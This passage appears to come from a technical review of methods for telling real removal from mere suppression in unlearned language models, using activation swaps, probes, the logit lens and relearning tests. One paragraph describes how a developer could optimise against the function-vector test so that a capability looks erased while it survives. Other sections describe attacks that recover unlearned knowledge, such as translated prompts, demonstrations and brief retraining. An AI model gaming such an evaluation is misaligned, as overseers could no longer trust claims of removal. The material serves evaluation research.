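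A low $\mathrm{Acc}_U(v^O)$ could mean either that the model has lost its French vocabulary or that its last few layers suppress French words. Distinguishing these cases requires another swap, later in the network.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, developed such a swap for facts. They run the original model on a question, replace its activations at one layer with the unlearned model's, and let the original finish. If the original still gives the right answer, the unlearned model's activations contained it. Let $\Delta_\ell^U$ be the drop in the answer's log-probability when the activations at layer $\ell$ come from the unlearned model, and $\Delta_\ell^R$ the drop when they come from a matched reference that never saw the fact. Over the layers where $\Delta_\ell^R$ exceeds 0.05, their Unlearning Depth Score is equivalent to

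$$\frac{\sum_\ell \min\!\big(\max(\Delta_\ell^U, 0),\, \Delta_\ell^R\big)}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^R}.$$

A score of 0 means the original model can recover the fact from the unlearned model's activations as well as from its own, and a score of 1 means it can recover the fact no better than from the reference model's activations. Lee and colleagues tested the score on one-billion-parameter Llama models, using facts about fictional authors. A model trained without half of the forget set scored 0.496. They also scored 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it. The score ranked a random pair, one from each group, correctly 97% of the time.

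For translation, the tester would check whether the original model can produce "chien" from the unlearned model's activations at, for example, two-thirds of the way up. Some evidence suggests that unlearning can leave the computation intact up to that point. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), activations stayed very close to their pre-unlearning values for the first two-thirds of the layers, then diverged sharply. Closeness is weaker evidence than a successful swap, because two activations can be nearly parallel and still differ in the small part the task depends on.

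### Controls

**Retained tasks.** Unlearning may rotate or stretch the activations, so that a vector from the original model no longer works in the unlearned one. Lee and colleagues describe a fact that appeared largely erased, scoring 0.801 on a scale from 0 to 1, when measured with the logit lens. This common tool converts intermediate activations straight into word scores with the model's output matrix, so it fails when the activations have moved. When they instead swapped the activations into the original model and let its remaining layers process them, the same fact scored 0.209. The tester should therefore also exchange vectors for a task that unlearning was meant to spare, such as translation into Spanish. If those exchanges fail too, a failure with French is only weak evidence of removal. This control would miss a distortion that occurs only on French prompts, which a vector trained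 inside the unlearned model could help to detect.

**A matched reference.** A successful activation swap does not show that the receiving model has the capability. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on facts about invented authors and a second copy on the same data without the forget set. Without any swap, the second copy predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, presumably because many are easy to guess. When they replaced its activation at the last token with the first copy's, it predicted all of them correctly, although it had never learned the facts. The transplanted activation already contained the answer, and any competent model could turn it into a word.

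A function vector can leak answers in the same way if it comes from a prompt with the same test input. The tester should take vectors from prompts that end in other words, and should run every swap on the reference $R$ too. The results can then go on a scale from the reference to the original:

$$E = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_U(v^O) - \mathrm{Acc}_R(v^O)}{\mathrm{Acc}_O(v^O) - \mathrm{Acc}_R(v^O)}, \qquad C = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_O(v^U) - \mathrm{Acc}_O(v^R)}{\mathrm{Acc}_O(v^O) - \mathrm{Acc}_O(v^R)}$$

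$E$ measures how much execution survives, and $C$ measures how much recognition survives. Both are 1 for a model like the original and 0 for one like the reference.

These swaps need a reference model trained from the same starting weights as the original. Two models trained from different random weights generally use different coordinates, so a vector from one has no meaning in the other. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem because both their copies came from the same pretrained model. The test is therefore cleanest for a capability that a developer adds by fine-tuning. If the model learned French in pretraining, the tester would first have to use retained tasks to fit a map between the two models' activations.

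A tester can still compare unlearned models with one another without a reference. Lee and colleagues ranked 150 unlearned models almost identically when they left the reference out (a rank correlation of 0.994), but they lost the scale that a claim of removal depends on.

The tester also needs a **deliberately suppressed model** that certainly still has the capability. Proud and Fram's geography models are a good example to follow, because they refused every question but still favoured the right answer among candidates. If the test indicates that a model trained only to refuse French has lost the capability, its results for other models can't be trusted.

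The heads that carry the task in the original model may not carry it in the unlearned one, so the tester would need to search for them again. Jiang and colleagues found that the ten most influential heads changed only slowly while they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, but they trained it on other tasks, whereas unlearning directly targets the task being tested. Todd and colleagues' search procedure would need some adaptation, because it averages head outputs over prompts that the model answers correctly, and an unlearned model may answer none correctly. The tester can instead average over all prompts and score each head by how much it raises the probability of the right word.

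### Reading the outcomes

In the table, "works" means a result well above the reference and close to the original, and "fails" means a result close to the reference. The late swap tests for the French word in the unlearned model's upper layers.

| Outcome | Original's vector in unlearned model | Unlearned model's vector in original | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example vectors lost, execution intact | Works | Fails | Suppression: the model can translate but no longer recognises the task from demonstrations |
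| Example vectors and execution both lost | Fails | Fails | Consistent with removal, if retained tasks transfer normally |
| Example vectors intact, attention moved | Works | Fails, but works when rebuilt with the original's weights | Suppression: the demonstrations still carry the task, but the last token attends to the wrong ones |
| Example vectors intact, execution lost | Fails | Works | The model recognises the task but the late swap finds no French word: vocabulary lost, or later layers no longer respond to the vector |
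| Nothing changed but the output | Usually fails | Works | Suppression: the late swap finds the French word |

Real results would often fall between these rows. The following numbers are invented for illustration. A developer starts from a model that knows no French and fine-tunes two copies, one on text that includes French (the original) and one on the same text with the French removed (the reference). The developer then unlearns French from the original, and the unlearned model scores zero on translation. The tester measures injection accuracy on 200 new words whose French forms do not resemble the English.

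| Source of the vector | Injected into original | Injected into unlearned model | Injected into reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Unlearned model | 0.20 | 0.05 | – |
| Reference | 0.14 | – | 0.04 |

Recognition is nearly gone, since $C = (0.20 - 0.14)/(0.80 - 0.14) \approx 0.09$. With 200 words, each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 0.03, so the unlearned model's vector is not clearly better than the reference's. But $E = (0.56 - 0.08)/(0.80 - 0.08) \approx 0.67$, so two-thirds of the ability to translate survives and only needs a trigger. A tester who measured only $C$ might miss this and report removal. If the Spanish vector loses little accuracy in the same move, for example from 0.78 to 0.74, the result matches the first row of the table. If the original's vector had scored 0.10 in the unlearned model, $E$ would be 0.03 and the second row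 would apply.

### Function vectors and accidental forgetting

The closest experiments on real models concern catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as a side effect of training on new ones. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on one task after another. After each task, they compared the function vectors for four general tests with the vectors from before training. On Hellaswag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, similarity to the old vector tracked performance closely, with an R-squared of 0.873 in one training sequence. The distance between old and new weights and the similarity of the final activations both tracked performance poorly. On a test of counting objects, where they describe no forgetting, vector similarity and performance were unrelated, so a changed vector need not mean that the model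 performs worse.

Jiang and colleagues also ran the half of the exchange that tests execution. Adding the original model's vector to the fine-tuned model raised its Hellaswag score by 7.3 points on average. Subtracting the vector of the newest training task also raised scores, in one case from 39.5 to 49.1. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes which function a prompt activates and rarely overwrites the function itself.

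That conclusion may not carry over to unlearning. By default, Jiang and colleagues trained only small additions to the query and value matrices in the attention heads and left the feed-forward networks unchanged. Such training can easily disturb recognition but leaves much of the machinery for execution intact. Many unlearning methods also change the feed-forward weights. In addition, the reported gains are the best over five possible layers, so they overstate the intervention's effect.

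One of their results shows that a test based on demonstrations can greatly overstate how much capability a model has lost. After Llama-2-7B-chat was trained on five classification tasks, its Hellaswag score with five demonstrations in the prompt fell from 58.95 to 24.21, but its score without demonstrations fell only from 57.89 to 47.37.

### Heads that oppose the right answer

A function vector is a sum over heads, and the sum can be small even when some heads strongly support the task. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt showed four pairs of digits labelled A or B under a hidden rule, such as A when the two digits add up to more than 7, and the model had to label a fifth pair. Some heads, called writers, supported the correct label, while others, called cancellers, suppressed it.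 Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family.

The balance between writers and cancellers varied across the six settings. In the smallest model, on one rule family, removing the writers lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged. The two groups cancelled almost completely only in this setting. In another, the three changes were −0.99, +0.21 and −0.78, so the writers had a much larger effect than the cancellers.

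These effects are small, and the models could barely do the task. Before any removal, they chose the right label 54.6 to 60.8% of the time. When Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with their averages instead of zero, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +7.4 points. Wang also selected heads by a different method from the one Todd and colleagues used, and it is unknown how much the two selections overlap.

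The finding still matters for unlearning, because a method could make a model fail by strengthening its cancellers while leaving its writers unchanged. Suppose writers add 1.0 to the score of the French word and cancellers subtract 0.3. If unlearning triples the cancellers' effect, the net support falls from 0.7 to 0.1 and the function vector looks almost lost, even though the writers still add 1.0.

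To detect this, the tester can split each example vector by head as well as by demonstration, and then switch off the cancelling heads. The tester has to include heads with negative effects in the search, which Todd and colleagues' ranking leaves out, and search on the French task itself, because heads' roles change between tasks. One group of heads that suppressed correct labels in a digit task supported correct answers in an antonym task, where removing the group lowered the correct antonym's score by 1.56. Removing cancelling heads also helps ordinary models, so a gain would point to suppression only if it were larger in the unlearned model than in both the original and the reference.

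### Why neither result is proof

Losing the function vector does not prove that the capability is gone, because the model might still follow an instruction such as "translate into French", which works through largely different heads. Opiełka and colleagues looked for heads that represent a relation, such as antonym or translation, in the same way across prompt formats. In four models, the top five such heads did not overlap with the top five function-vector heads. Information about the task could therefore survive in heads that the test does not cover.

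Unlearning may also damage a model's general ability to use prompts. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) found that unlearned models often fail to use the forgotten information even when the prompt supplies it. In one case, adding a term to the unlearning objective to preserve this ability raised the score on questions that supplied the information from 0.001 to 0.868, with almost no change in how much the model had forgotten. Even when prompts fail, the capability may still be easy to restore by retraining. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), no prompt-based attempt recovered the forgotten material from an unlearned Yi-6B model, but retraining raised its score to 78.21, close to the original 78.90.

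An intact vector does not prove that the model retained the capability either, since the procedure the vector triggers may be gone. A model that has never seen French might also form part of the vector by inferring from "sea → mer" that the answer should be a single foreign word. This is why $C$ subtracts the reference's result.

A developer who knows about the test could also optimize against it. Jiang and colleagues added a penalty on changes in the function-vector heads during fine-tuning, which kept the vectors stable and reduced forgetting. A developer could reverse that penalty to push the French vector away from its old direction while leaving the translation machinery intact. The vector would then look lost, and only the swap that tests execution would show that the machinery remained.

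### Demonstrations that teach the task again

Every example vector comes from a prompt that shows how to do the task, so the model might succeed only because it has just learned the task from the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "ununlearning" for cases where a prompt brings back knowledge that a developer removed, or supplies knowledge that the model never had. Its example is a model that has perfectly unlearned what a tiger is but retains the concepts of cats and stripes. If a user defines a tiger as a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. Removing the concept of stripes as well would damage the model's knowledge of zebras. Shumailov and colleagues argue this conceptually, without experiments, and stress that it applies even to a model retrained from scratch without the forbidden material.

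The matched reference answers the objection as far as measurement goes. The tester gives the unlearned model and the reference the same $n$ demonstrations and compares their accuracy on new words:

$$G(n) = \mathrm{Acc}_U(n) - \mathrm{Acc}_R(n)$$

If the models learn the task from the demonstrations in the prompt, both improve and $G$ stays near zero. If the unlearned model reaches 45% with ten demonstrations and the reference reaches 10%, the difference must come from something the unlearned model kept.

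How much a model can learn from a prompt depends on the task. Ten English-French word pairs can show that the task is translation, but they do not give the French for "dog" unless "dog" is one of them. A model can, however, learn a rule about length entirely from ten labelled strings. Re-teaching is therefore a greater concern for short procedures than for skills that rely on a large store of knowledge.

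The comparison assumes that both models learn equally well from prompts, which the results in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* put in doubt. The tester can check this assumption with a task that neither model has seen, such as mapping colours to arbitrary code words. If the unlearned model learns this task more slowly than the reference, it may still have the capability even if $G$ is zero.

A model that matches the reference on every measure here could still translate for a user who pastes a French dictionary into the prompt. Matching the reference therefore does not resolve the safety concern that Shumailov and colleagues raise. They conclude that developers who want to prevent a model from doing something must also filter its inputs and outputs.

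## Can internal measurements tell removal from suppression?

Researchers already apply internal measurements to unlearned models that are simpler than the tests proposed in the previous section. Some test whether the activations still contain the forgotten answer, and others measure how much unlearning changed the activations. These measurements can detect knowledge that no longer appears in a model's answers, but they can also miss knowledge that brief retraining restores, so passing them does not prove that the knowledge was removed.

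### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that a tester trains on a model's activations, leaving the model itself unchanged. For an activation $h$ from one layer, it gives each label $c$, such as a city, the probability

$$p(c \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot h + b_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(w_{c'} \cdot h + b_{c'})} .$$

The tester fits the weights $w_c$ and offsets $b_c$ on some activations and measures accuracy on others. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes this accuracy as a proxy for how accessible the information is. High accuracy does not show that the model uses the information. The information may also be present when accuracy is low, but in a form that a linear classifier cannot extract.

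Probe accuracy also needs a matched reference. In the image classifiers of *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a probe recognised the class to be forgotten 98.2% of the time in the original model and still 45.1% of the time in a model retrained without that class. The 46.0% accuracy after one unlearning method was therefore about as low as it should be, since it nearly matched the retrained model. After amnesiac unlearning, the probe still recognised the class 74.7% of the time, although the model itself never identified it correctly.

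Probe accuracy below chance can mean that the information is still present. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained probes to distinguish passages that a model had memorised from close paraphrases. They then trained Pythia-70M, a small language model, so that the two kinds of passage no longer differed along the direction the probe used. At the deepest layer, a new probe put every held-out passage in the wrong class. Swapping the two labels would turn this 0% accuracy into 100%, so it is not evidence of perfect erasure. Rupa and Andy therefore report the larger of $a$ and $1-a$ for an accuracy $a$. This correction needs its own baseline, because with shuffled labels the best corrected accuracy over five depths reached 92.9% about one time in twenty.

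More powerful probes can find what linear ones miss. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a new output layer for each layer of an unlearned model to generate whole answers from that layer's activations. They used 80% of the forget questions for training and the rest for testing. On hazardous biology, RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of three unlearning methods, and earlier linear probes had found little in RMU models. The new output layers nevertheless recovered substantially more from RMU than from the other two. The study compared the unlearned models with the original but not with a model that was never taught the material, so it is unclear how much the output layers learned from their own training.

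They also explain how activations can hold information that never affects the output. A model turns its last activation $h$ into word scores $Wh$. Suppose that adding a vector $v$ to $h$ raises every score by the same amount $\lambda$. The softmax cancels any equal change, so

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W(h+v)\big) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(Wh + \lambda\mathbf{1}\big) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh).$$

The model's answers then reveal nothing about how far $h$ extends along $v$, but a probe can read it directly.

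### The logit lens

For the activation $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, the logit lens from the previous section gives the word scores

$$z_\ell = W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling the model normally applies before its output matrix. The lens has no trained parts, so it cannot learn the answer by itself. It shows the depth at which an answer appears or disappears. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies it to the task of counting the characters in a word, to find where the model suppresses a correct count that earlier layers had encoded.

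The lens can still miss an answer when unlearning has rotated the activations, as in Lee and colleagues' example in the previous section.

### Activation drift

Drift measures compare activations before and after unlearning without looking for any particular answer. The simplest is the relative distance $\|h^U - h^O\| / \|h^O\|$ between the unlearned and original models' activations for the same prompt. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of activations. In its linear form, if $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations for the same prompts, one prompt per row and with column means subtracted, then

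$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* takes a CKA near 1 as a sign that forgetting is reversible and a persistently low CKA as a sign that it is irreversible. But how far activations move doesn't determine how much information they lose. Suppose two prompts have the activations (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the sign of the second number encodes the answer. Setting that number to zero erases the answer while moving each point by only 1, whereas doubling both numbers preserves the answer and moves each point by about 3.2.

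Lee and colleagues also tried other measurements on the two groups of models, trained with and without the forget set, that they had used to test activation swapping. They scored each measurement by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of random members of two groups, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(s_A > s_B) + \tfrac12 \Pr(s_A = s_B).$$

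A value of 1 means every member of the first group scores higher, 0.5 means the measurement does not distinguish the groups, and 0 means every member scores lower. CKA reached 0.648, the logit lens 0.927 and activation swapping 0.971.

But a measure based only on the probabilities of right and wrong answers also reached 0.947. Neither group contained an unlearned model, so the test shows only whether a measurement can tell taught models from never-taught ones, which is easier than telling suppressed models from never-taught ones.

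### Kaleem's three kinds of model

In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) built suppressed models for this purpose. The training data covered 156 invented people, each with a birth city drawn from a list of 12. The models had to forget 48 of the people and retain 60, and no model learned about the remaining 48, who served as controls. Every city was a single token, so each measurement could score the same answer. Kaleem ran the experiment on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters, 12 layers) and Qwen3-0.6B-Base (596 million parameters, 28 layers).

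The taught model was trained on the cities of all 108 people until it answered almost perfectly. The never-taught model started from the same base model and trained for the same number of passes, but its training data left out the 48 people to be forgotten. Kaleem trained three copies with different random seeds. For the suppressed models, Kaleem applied NPO to the taught model but updated only its top layers (the last one or three in GPT-2, and the last one or seven in Qwen3). Every activation below those layers stayed identical to the taught model's, so the lower layers kept whatever they had encoded about the cities.

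Kaleem compared only models with a similar balance of forgetting and damage. A model qualified if it answered at most 15% of the forget questions correctly, kept at least 80% of the taught model's accuracy on retained people, and had a perplexity at most 1.2 times the taught model's. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss on ordinary text, so higher values mean worse prediction.

The measurements gave one score per forgotten person, and the AUROC compared these scores with those of a never-taught model. The probes were never trained on prompts about the people they were tested on. To measure the relearning gain, Kaleem fine-tuned a model on half of the forgotten people, measured how much its accuracy rose on the other half, and compared this rise with the rise after fine-tuning on control people. One invented person's birth city does not help predict another's, so a large gain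 suggests that the model still held the cities that were left out of the fine-tuning.

The suppressed models' answers did not distinguish them from never-taught models, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.55 on the training questions and 0.51 to 0.58 on paraphrases. The AUROC was higher for probes at the last layer (0.81 to 0.89), the highest logit lens reading in the middle layers (0.88 to 1.00), and the relearning gain (0.65 to 0.80). The other two never-taught copies mostly stayed between 0.44 and 0.56, so differences between random seeds cannot explain the probe and lens results.

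### When the measurements disagree

Kaleem then applied the measurements to NPO and RMU models in which unlearning could change every layer or a group of deeper layers. The table gives AUROCs against a never-taught model. They are all for Qwen3, except the relearning range for suppressed models, which also covers GPT-2.

| Measurement | Suppressed models | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
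| Logit lens, peak in the middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Log-probability of the correct city | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

Probes identified the cities with 10% accuracy on the RMU model and 11 to 17% on the NPO models, compared with 10% on the never-taught model. Although these results alone would suggest that both methods had removed the facts, the RMU model relearned the held-out cities much more readily than the never-taught model did, and the logit lens still detected part of the signal in the RMU model's middle layers.

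The relearning evidence is weaker for NPO. With 48 people in each group, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 can be as large as 0.06, so values of 0.58 to 0.61 are not far from chance. All three NPO runs were above 0.5, though, and GPT-2 gave similar results, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.61 for probes and 0.69 and 0.61 for relearning gains. Kaleem measured the relearning gain on only one never-taught copy, so the normal variation between copies is unknown.

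Kaleem suggests that relearning depends on weights that remain close to the taught model's even after the activations no longer contain a linear trace of the answer. The Korean experiment also supports this, since two models with nearly equal outputs relearned at different speeds. Probes do sometimes detect what remains after unlearning. Rupa and Andy trained a small transformer that had memorised nine secrets to imitate one that had not. Its probability of reciting a secret fell below 0.003%, but a probe still reached 92.2%, compared with at most 66.1% on the model it imitated.

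Getting models to qualify was difficult, which limits the comparison. On GPT-2, RMU never qualified, and NPO qualified in two of three runs. On Qwen3, RMU barely qualified after extra training, and two of the three NPO runs qualified only after Kaleem raised the perplexity limit to 1.35.

### Pushing an answer below the never-taught level

The last row of the table shows a sign of unlearning visible in the outputs. A never-taught model should not rate a person's true city as less likely than other cities. Every unlearned model in Kaleem's study gave that city a far lower probability than the never-taught model did.

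Log-probabilities in this study are in nats (natural-log units), so a fall of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7. The never-taught GPT-2 gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0 nats. The suppressed versions averaged −46 and −28, and the NPO versions averaged −33 and −36. The smallest gap in the study, for RMU on Qwen3, was 7.8 nats, which makes the city about 2,400 times less probable.

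Some of this is general damage, because NPO also lowered the correct city's log-probability by 10 to 17 nats for control people. For forgotten people, it fell a further 8 to 10 nats on GPT-2 and 13 to 32 on Qwen3. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) reports the same kind of over-suppression in another set of models.

This test needs only output probabilities and a matched reference model. It can show that a model differs from one that never learned the answer, but not whether the knowledge survives. For example, if an unlearned translator gave "chien" a far lower probability than a model that had never seen French, a tester would know that somebody had trained the translator against the word, but not whether it could still produce the word after a little retraining.

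### A drift rule that fails

An earlier, unpublished version of Kaleem's study treated a change as specific to the forgotten facts if activations moved at least 1.5 times as far on forget prompts as on control prompts. Kaleem tested this rule on LEACE, a method that provably removes all linearly readable information about a concept. After LEACE, probe accuracy was zero at every layer. But on GPT-2 the ratio of movement on forget prompts to movement on control prompts was only 1.08 to 1.40, so a real removal of linear information failed the test.

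The rule also accepted a failed unlearning run, the Qwen3 model with only its last layer unfrozen. The ratio at that layer was 1.60, although the 27 layers below were unchanged. Probes found almost nothing after either RMU or NPO, but the rule accepted RMU, with ratios of 2.9 to 3.4, and rejected every NPO run, with ratios of 1.04 to 1.24.

### Late changes in multilingual models

The location of drift may be more informative than its size. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on questions about 200 fictitious authors, then trained the models to answer "I don't know" about two of those authors, in one of five languages. The paper found sharp divergence only in the last third of the layers.

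Some results suggest that the languages share an early stage of processing. A Qwen model that had learned the facts in Turkish answered 99% of the questions correctly in Turkish and 11% in English. Unlearning in English still lowered the Turkish score by 55 points. Before unlearning, a model that had learned the facts in English scored 61 points higher on German questions when told to reply in English. It could evidently find answers to German questions that it could not express in German.

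The researchers conclude that unlearning mostly suppresses the answer in late layers. To test this, they made the models unlearn other authors, recorded how the activations changed, and subtracted that change from the unlearned model's activations as it answered. This recovered about half of the lost performance in Qwen and 90% of it in Gemma. These figures are upper limits because the researchers tuned the strength of the correction on the forgotten questions themselves.

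Principal component analysis, which plots activations along the directions in which they vary most, suggests changes in earlier layers. For Chinese questions, the activations of the fine-tuned and unlearned models had separated by layer 10 of Qwen, and the unlearned model's activations did not move back towards the base model's. That lack of movement is little evidence for or against removal, because the base model had not learned about any of the 200 authors. The matched reference would be a model fine-tuned on only the other 198, and there is no reason to expect its activations to match the base model's either.

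### Scattered activations

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a measure that needs no reference model. For each question about a person or story, they replace the identifying names and subtract the new activation from the old one. The difference should reflect what the model associates with the name. They divide the differences into ten batches, compute the average direction $d_b$ of each batch at length 1, and measure how much these directions scatter:

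$$D = \operatorname{mean}_{b \ne b'} \|d_b - d_{b'}\|^2 = 2 - 2\bar c$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average cosine between two directions. The idea is that questions about a familiar subject shift the activations in a consistent direction, which makes $D$ small.

$D$ was higher for fictitious authors than for Harry Potter in all ten models tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters. The average gap was 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 2. However, the comparison may be flawed because the Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world, while the 100 questions about fictitious authors must cover at least five people, since the benchmark has 20 questions for each. Directions for unrelated people might scatter even if a model had learned facts about all of them.

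Peleg and colleagues then unlearned Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare from three models with five methods, and tried to recover the knowledge. Demonstrations in the prompt recovered less from models with more scatter (rank correlation −0.51 over about 45 runs). For two other attacks, an optimised string of text and a vector added to the activations, related measures of scatter correlated positively with recovery (0.45 and 0.48). A tester who does not know which attack to expect therefore cannot tell whether high scatter means the knowledge is harder or easier to recover.

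### Verifying that an unlearning procedure ran

*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) presents a verifier that examines activations, because a provider can return answers that only look like those of an unlearned model. The verifier runs the original and submitted models on the forget data and an equal number of retained examples. For each example, it measures how four properties change between the models: which units are most active, the direction of the activation, which other examples are nearest, and how well similar examples surround it.

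The verifier subtracts the average change on retained examples from the average change on forget examples. It then shuffles examples between the two groups many times to see how large a difference chance would produce. It accepts the claim if the difference is unusually large on at least two of the four measures. On image classifiers, its accuracy averaged 98.9% for requests to forget a whole class and 94.9% for requests to forget individual images. In one set of tests, removing the retained examples lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 84.2% for classes and from 95.7% to 77.4% for images.

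These figures measure how well the verifier detects whether a provider carried out an unlearning procedure, not whether the information is gone. The verifier accepted more than 98% of class requests handled by amnesiac unlearning, the method that left a probe accuracy of 74.7% in *Erased, but Not Gone*. It also accepted 84.2% of class requests when the provider had left out only three-quarters of the data, so it can pass incomplete removal.

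### From facts to tasks

Kaleem uses small models and single-token facts, which a model either stores or lacks. A task capability has to work on new inputs and may involve many layers, so the same measurements could work differently for it.

The closest evidence comes from *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), in which Luo, Lee and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar. Each symbol could expand into several equivalent pairs of symbols, over three or four levels. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only some of these expansions (half of them in the main experiment). The models soon stopped producing the omitted expansions. But replacing a permitted expansion in the prompt with an omitted equivalent still gave almost the same activation, and the models still used omitted expansions to predict what came next.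 This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo and colleagues found that, in ordinary fine-tuning, the time to suppression was proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the time to loss of the underlying representation was proportional to $1/\eta^2$. A learning rate ten times smaller would therefore delay suppression tenfold and loss of the representation a hundredfold. A model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one showed a similar gap. A translation model might likewise stop writing French long before it stops understanding it. Unlearning objectives may damage the representation sooner than ordinary fine-tuning does.

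A calibration study like Kaleem's should be feasible for tasks, because researchers have already built reference models for simple tasks. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) compares chess models that had never learned to predict moves with models that had learned and then lost the skill. Starting from the same probability of a legal move, the never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn the skill as the models that had lost it.

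Building the suppressed model is harder. Freezing the lower layers guarantees that a fact survives if those layers already encode it. Kim and colleagues found that a never-taught model can turn an encoded fact into words as well as a taught one can, so the upper layers need no training on the fact. In translation, the upper layers may perform part of the task, and retraining them could remove that ability. A tester could check this by joining the frozen lower layers to the upper layers of a never-taught model that started from the same weights. If the combined model translates, the frozen layers contain what the never-taught model lacks.

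The probes would need a different target too. Kaleem's probes worked on new people because the answer was always one of the same 12 cities, but each English word has its own French translation, and a probe cannot predict a label missing from its training data. Training on many word pairs might also teach the probe to translate. The probe could instead predict the grammatical gender of a word's French translation, which needs only two labels and works on new words. Spanish would give some clues to the gender, so the baseline would have to be the probe's accuracy on the never-taught model.

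Yoon and colleagues call for held-out tests of the capability, with results compared against a retrained reference model. For translation, the tests should use whole sentences and ask in several ways, because erasure can vary with the type of question. In one model Lee and colleagues examined, the erasure score was 0.624 for yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 for every other type, on a scale where 1 means complete erasure. The overall average of 0.076 did not show this difference.

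## Does the capability return under other questions, retraining or lower precision?

Internal measurements can miss what a little retraining restores, so testers also try to bring the capability back. They ask in other ways, retrain the model briefly or round its weights, and then measure how much returns. One simple summary is the recovered share,

$$\rho = \frac{M_{\text{after}} - M_{\text{unlearned}}}{M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

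where $M$ is the score on the target task. The share is 0 if nothing comes back and 1 if everything does. It means little without two further figures: how much the unlearning had taken away, and how much effort the tester spent. In published experiments, brief retraining usually restores a large share, even in models that no change of question could help. The main exception is a model trained from fresh weights to imitate an unlearned one.

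### Asking differently

Changing the question is the easiest test to run. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) gave unlearned models the same multiple-choice questions reworded, translated, or preceded by five solved questions on another subject. In the most striking case, translating computer-security questions into Farsi raised the accuracy of an unlearned Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 1.0% to 17.8%.

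Both figures are below the 25% expected from guessing because the model often gave no valid answer. When it did answer, it was right 51.4% of the time in English and 46.8% in Farsi, close to the original model's 46.6%. It must therefore have answered about 2% of the questions in English and 38% in Farsi. Translation made the model answer more often but not more accurately, as one would expect if unlearning had mostly suppressed its answers.

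Proud and Fram's result needs a similar correction. Their geography models refused every question but usually picked the true answer when it was among the candidates. Over all 159 facts, the models picked correctly 83.7% of the time, while the majority answer of the smaller model that proposed the candidates was correct 85.2% of the time. Proud and Fram had also looked at some of these facts while designing the experiment.

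They found a wider gap between formats with RMU. After the deepest edits, the models ranked the true completion of a geography statement first only 47 to 60% of the time. When asked whether each candidate was correct, the same models gave the true answer the highest probability of "Yes" for every fact, in all eight runs. All of these edits damaged other abilities beyond the limits set in advance, which made them too destructive to use, yet the models could still recognise the facts.

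Changing the prompt can also fail to restore the capability. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, the unlearned Yi-6B model that recovered only through retraining scored 0.00% on the forget set, and adding five demonstrations to the prompt raised this only to 0.01%. In Doshi and Stickland's tests, by contrast, five solved chemistry questions raised another model's biology accuracy from 11.7% to 39.6%.

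The results probably differ because the Yi-6B model was more badly damaged. Doshi and Stickland kept only models that still scored above 50% on a test of general knowledge. The Yi-6B model had gone through 100 successive rounds of gradient ascent, and in a slightly gentler run of the same kind, accuracy on retained text also fell, from 65.5% to 6.2%. A model that can barely continue ordinary text cannot use demonstrations, so the failure of demonstrations to restore a capability is weak evidence that unlearning removed anything specific.

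### Removing Perl from Qwen3-8B

Most recovery tests concern facts. Proud and Fram also tried to remove a task capability, Perl programming, from Qwen3-8B. They gave the model 33 programming problems, sampled four programs for each, and ran every program against a set of tests, because an edited model can still write plausible Perl that doesn't work. They measured the loss of capability as $L = 1 - p/p_0$, where $p$ is the share of programs that pass after the edit and $p_0$ is the share that passed before it.

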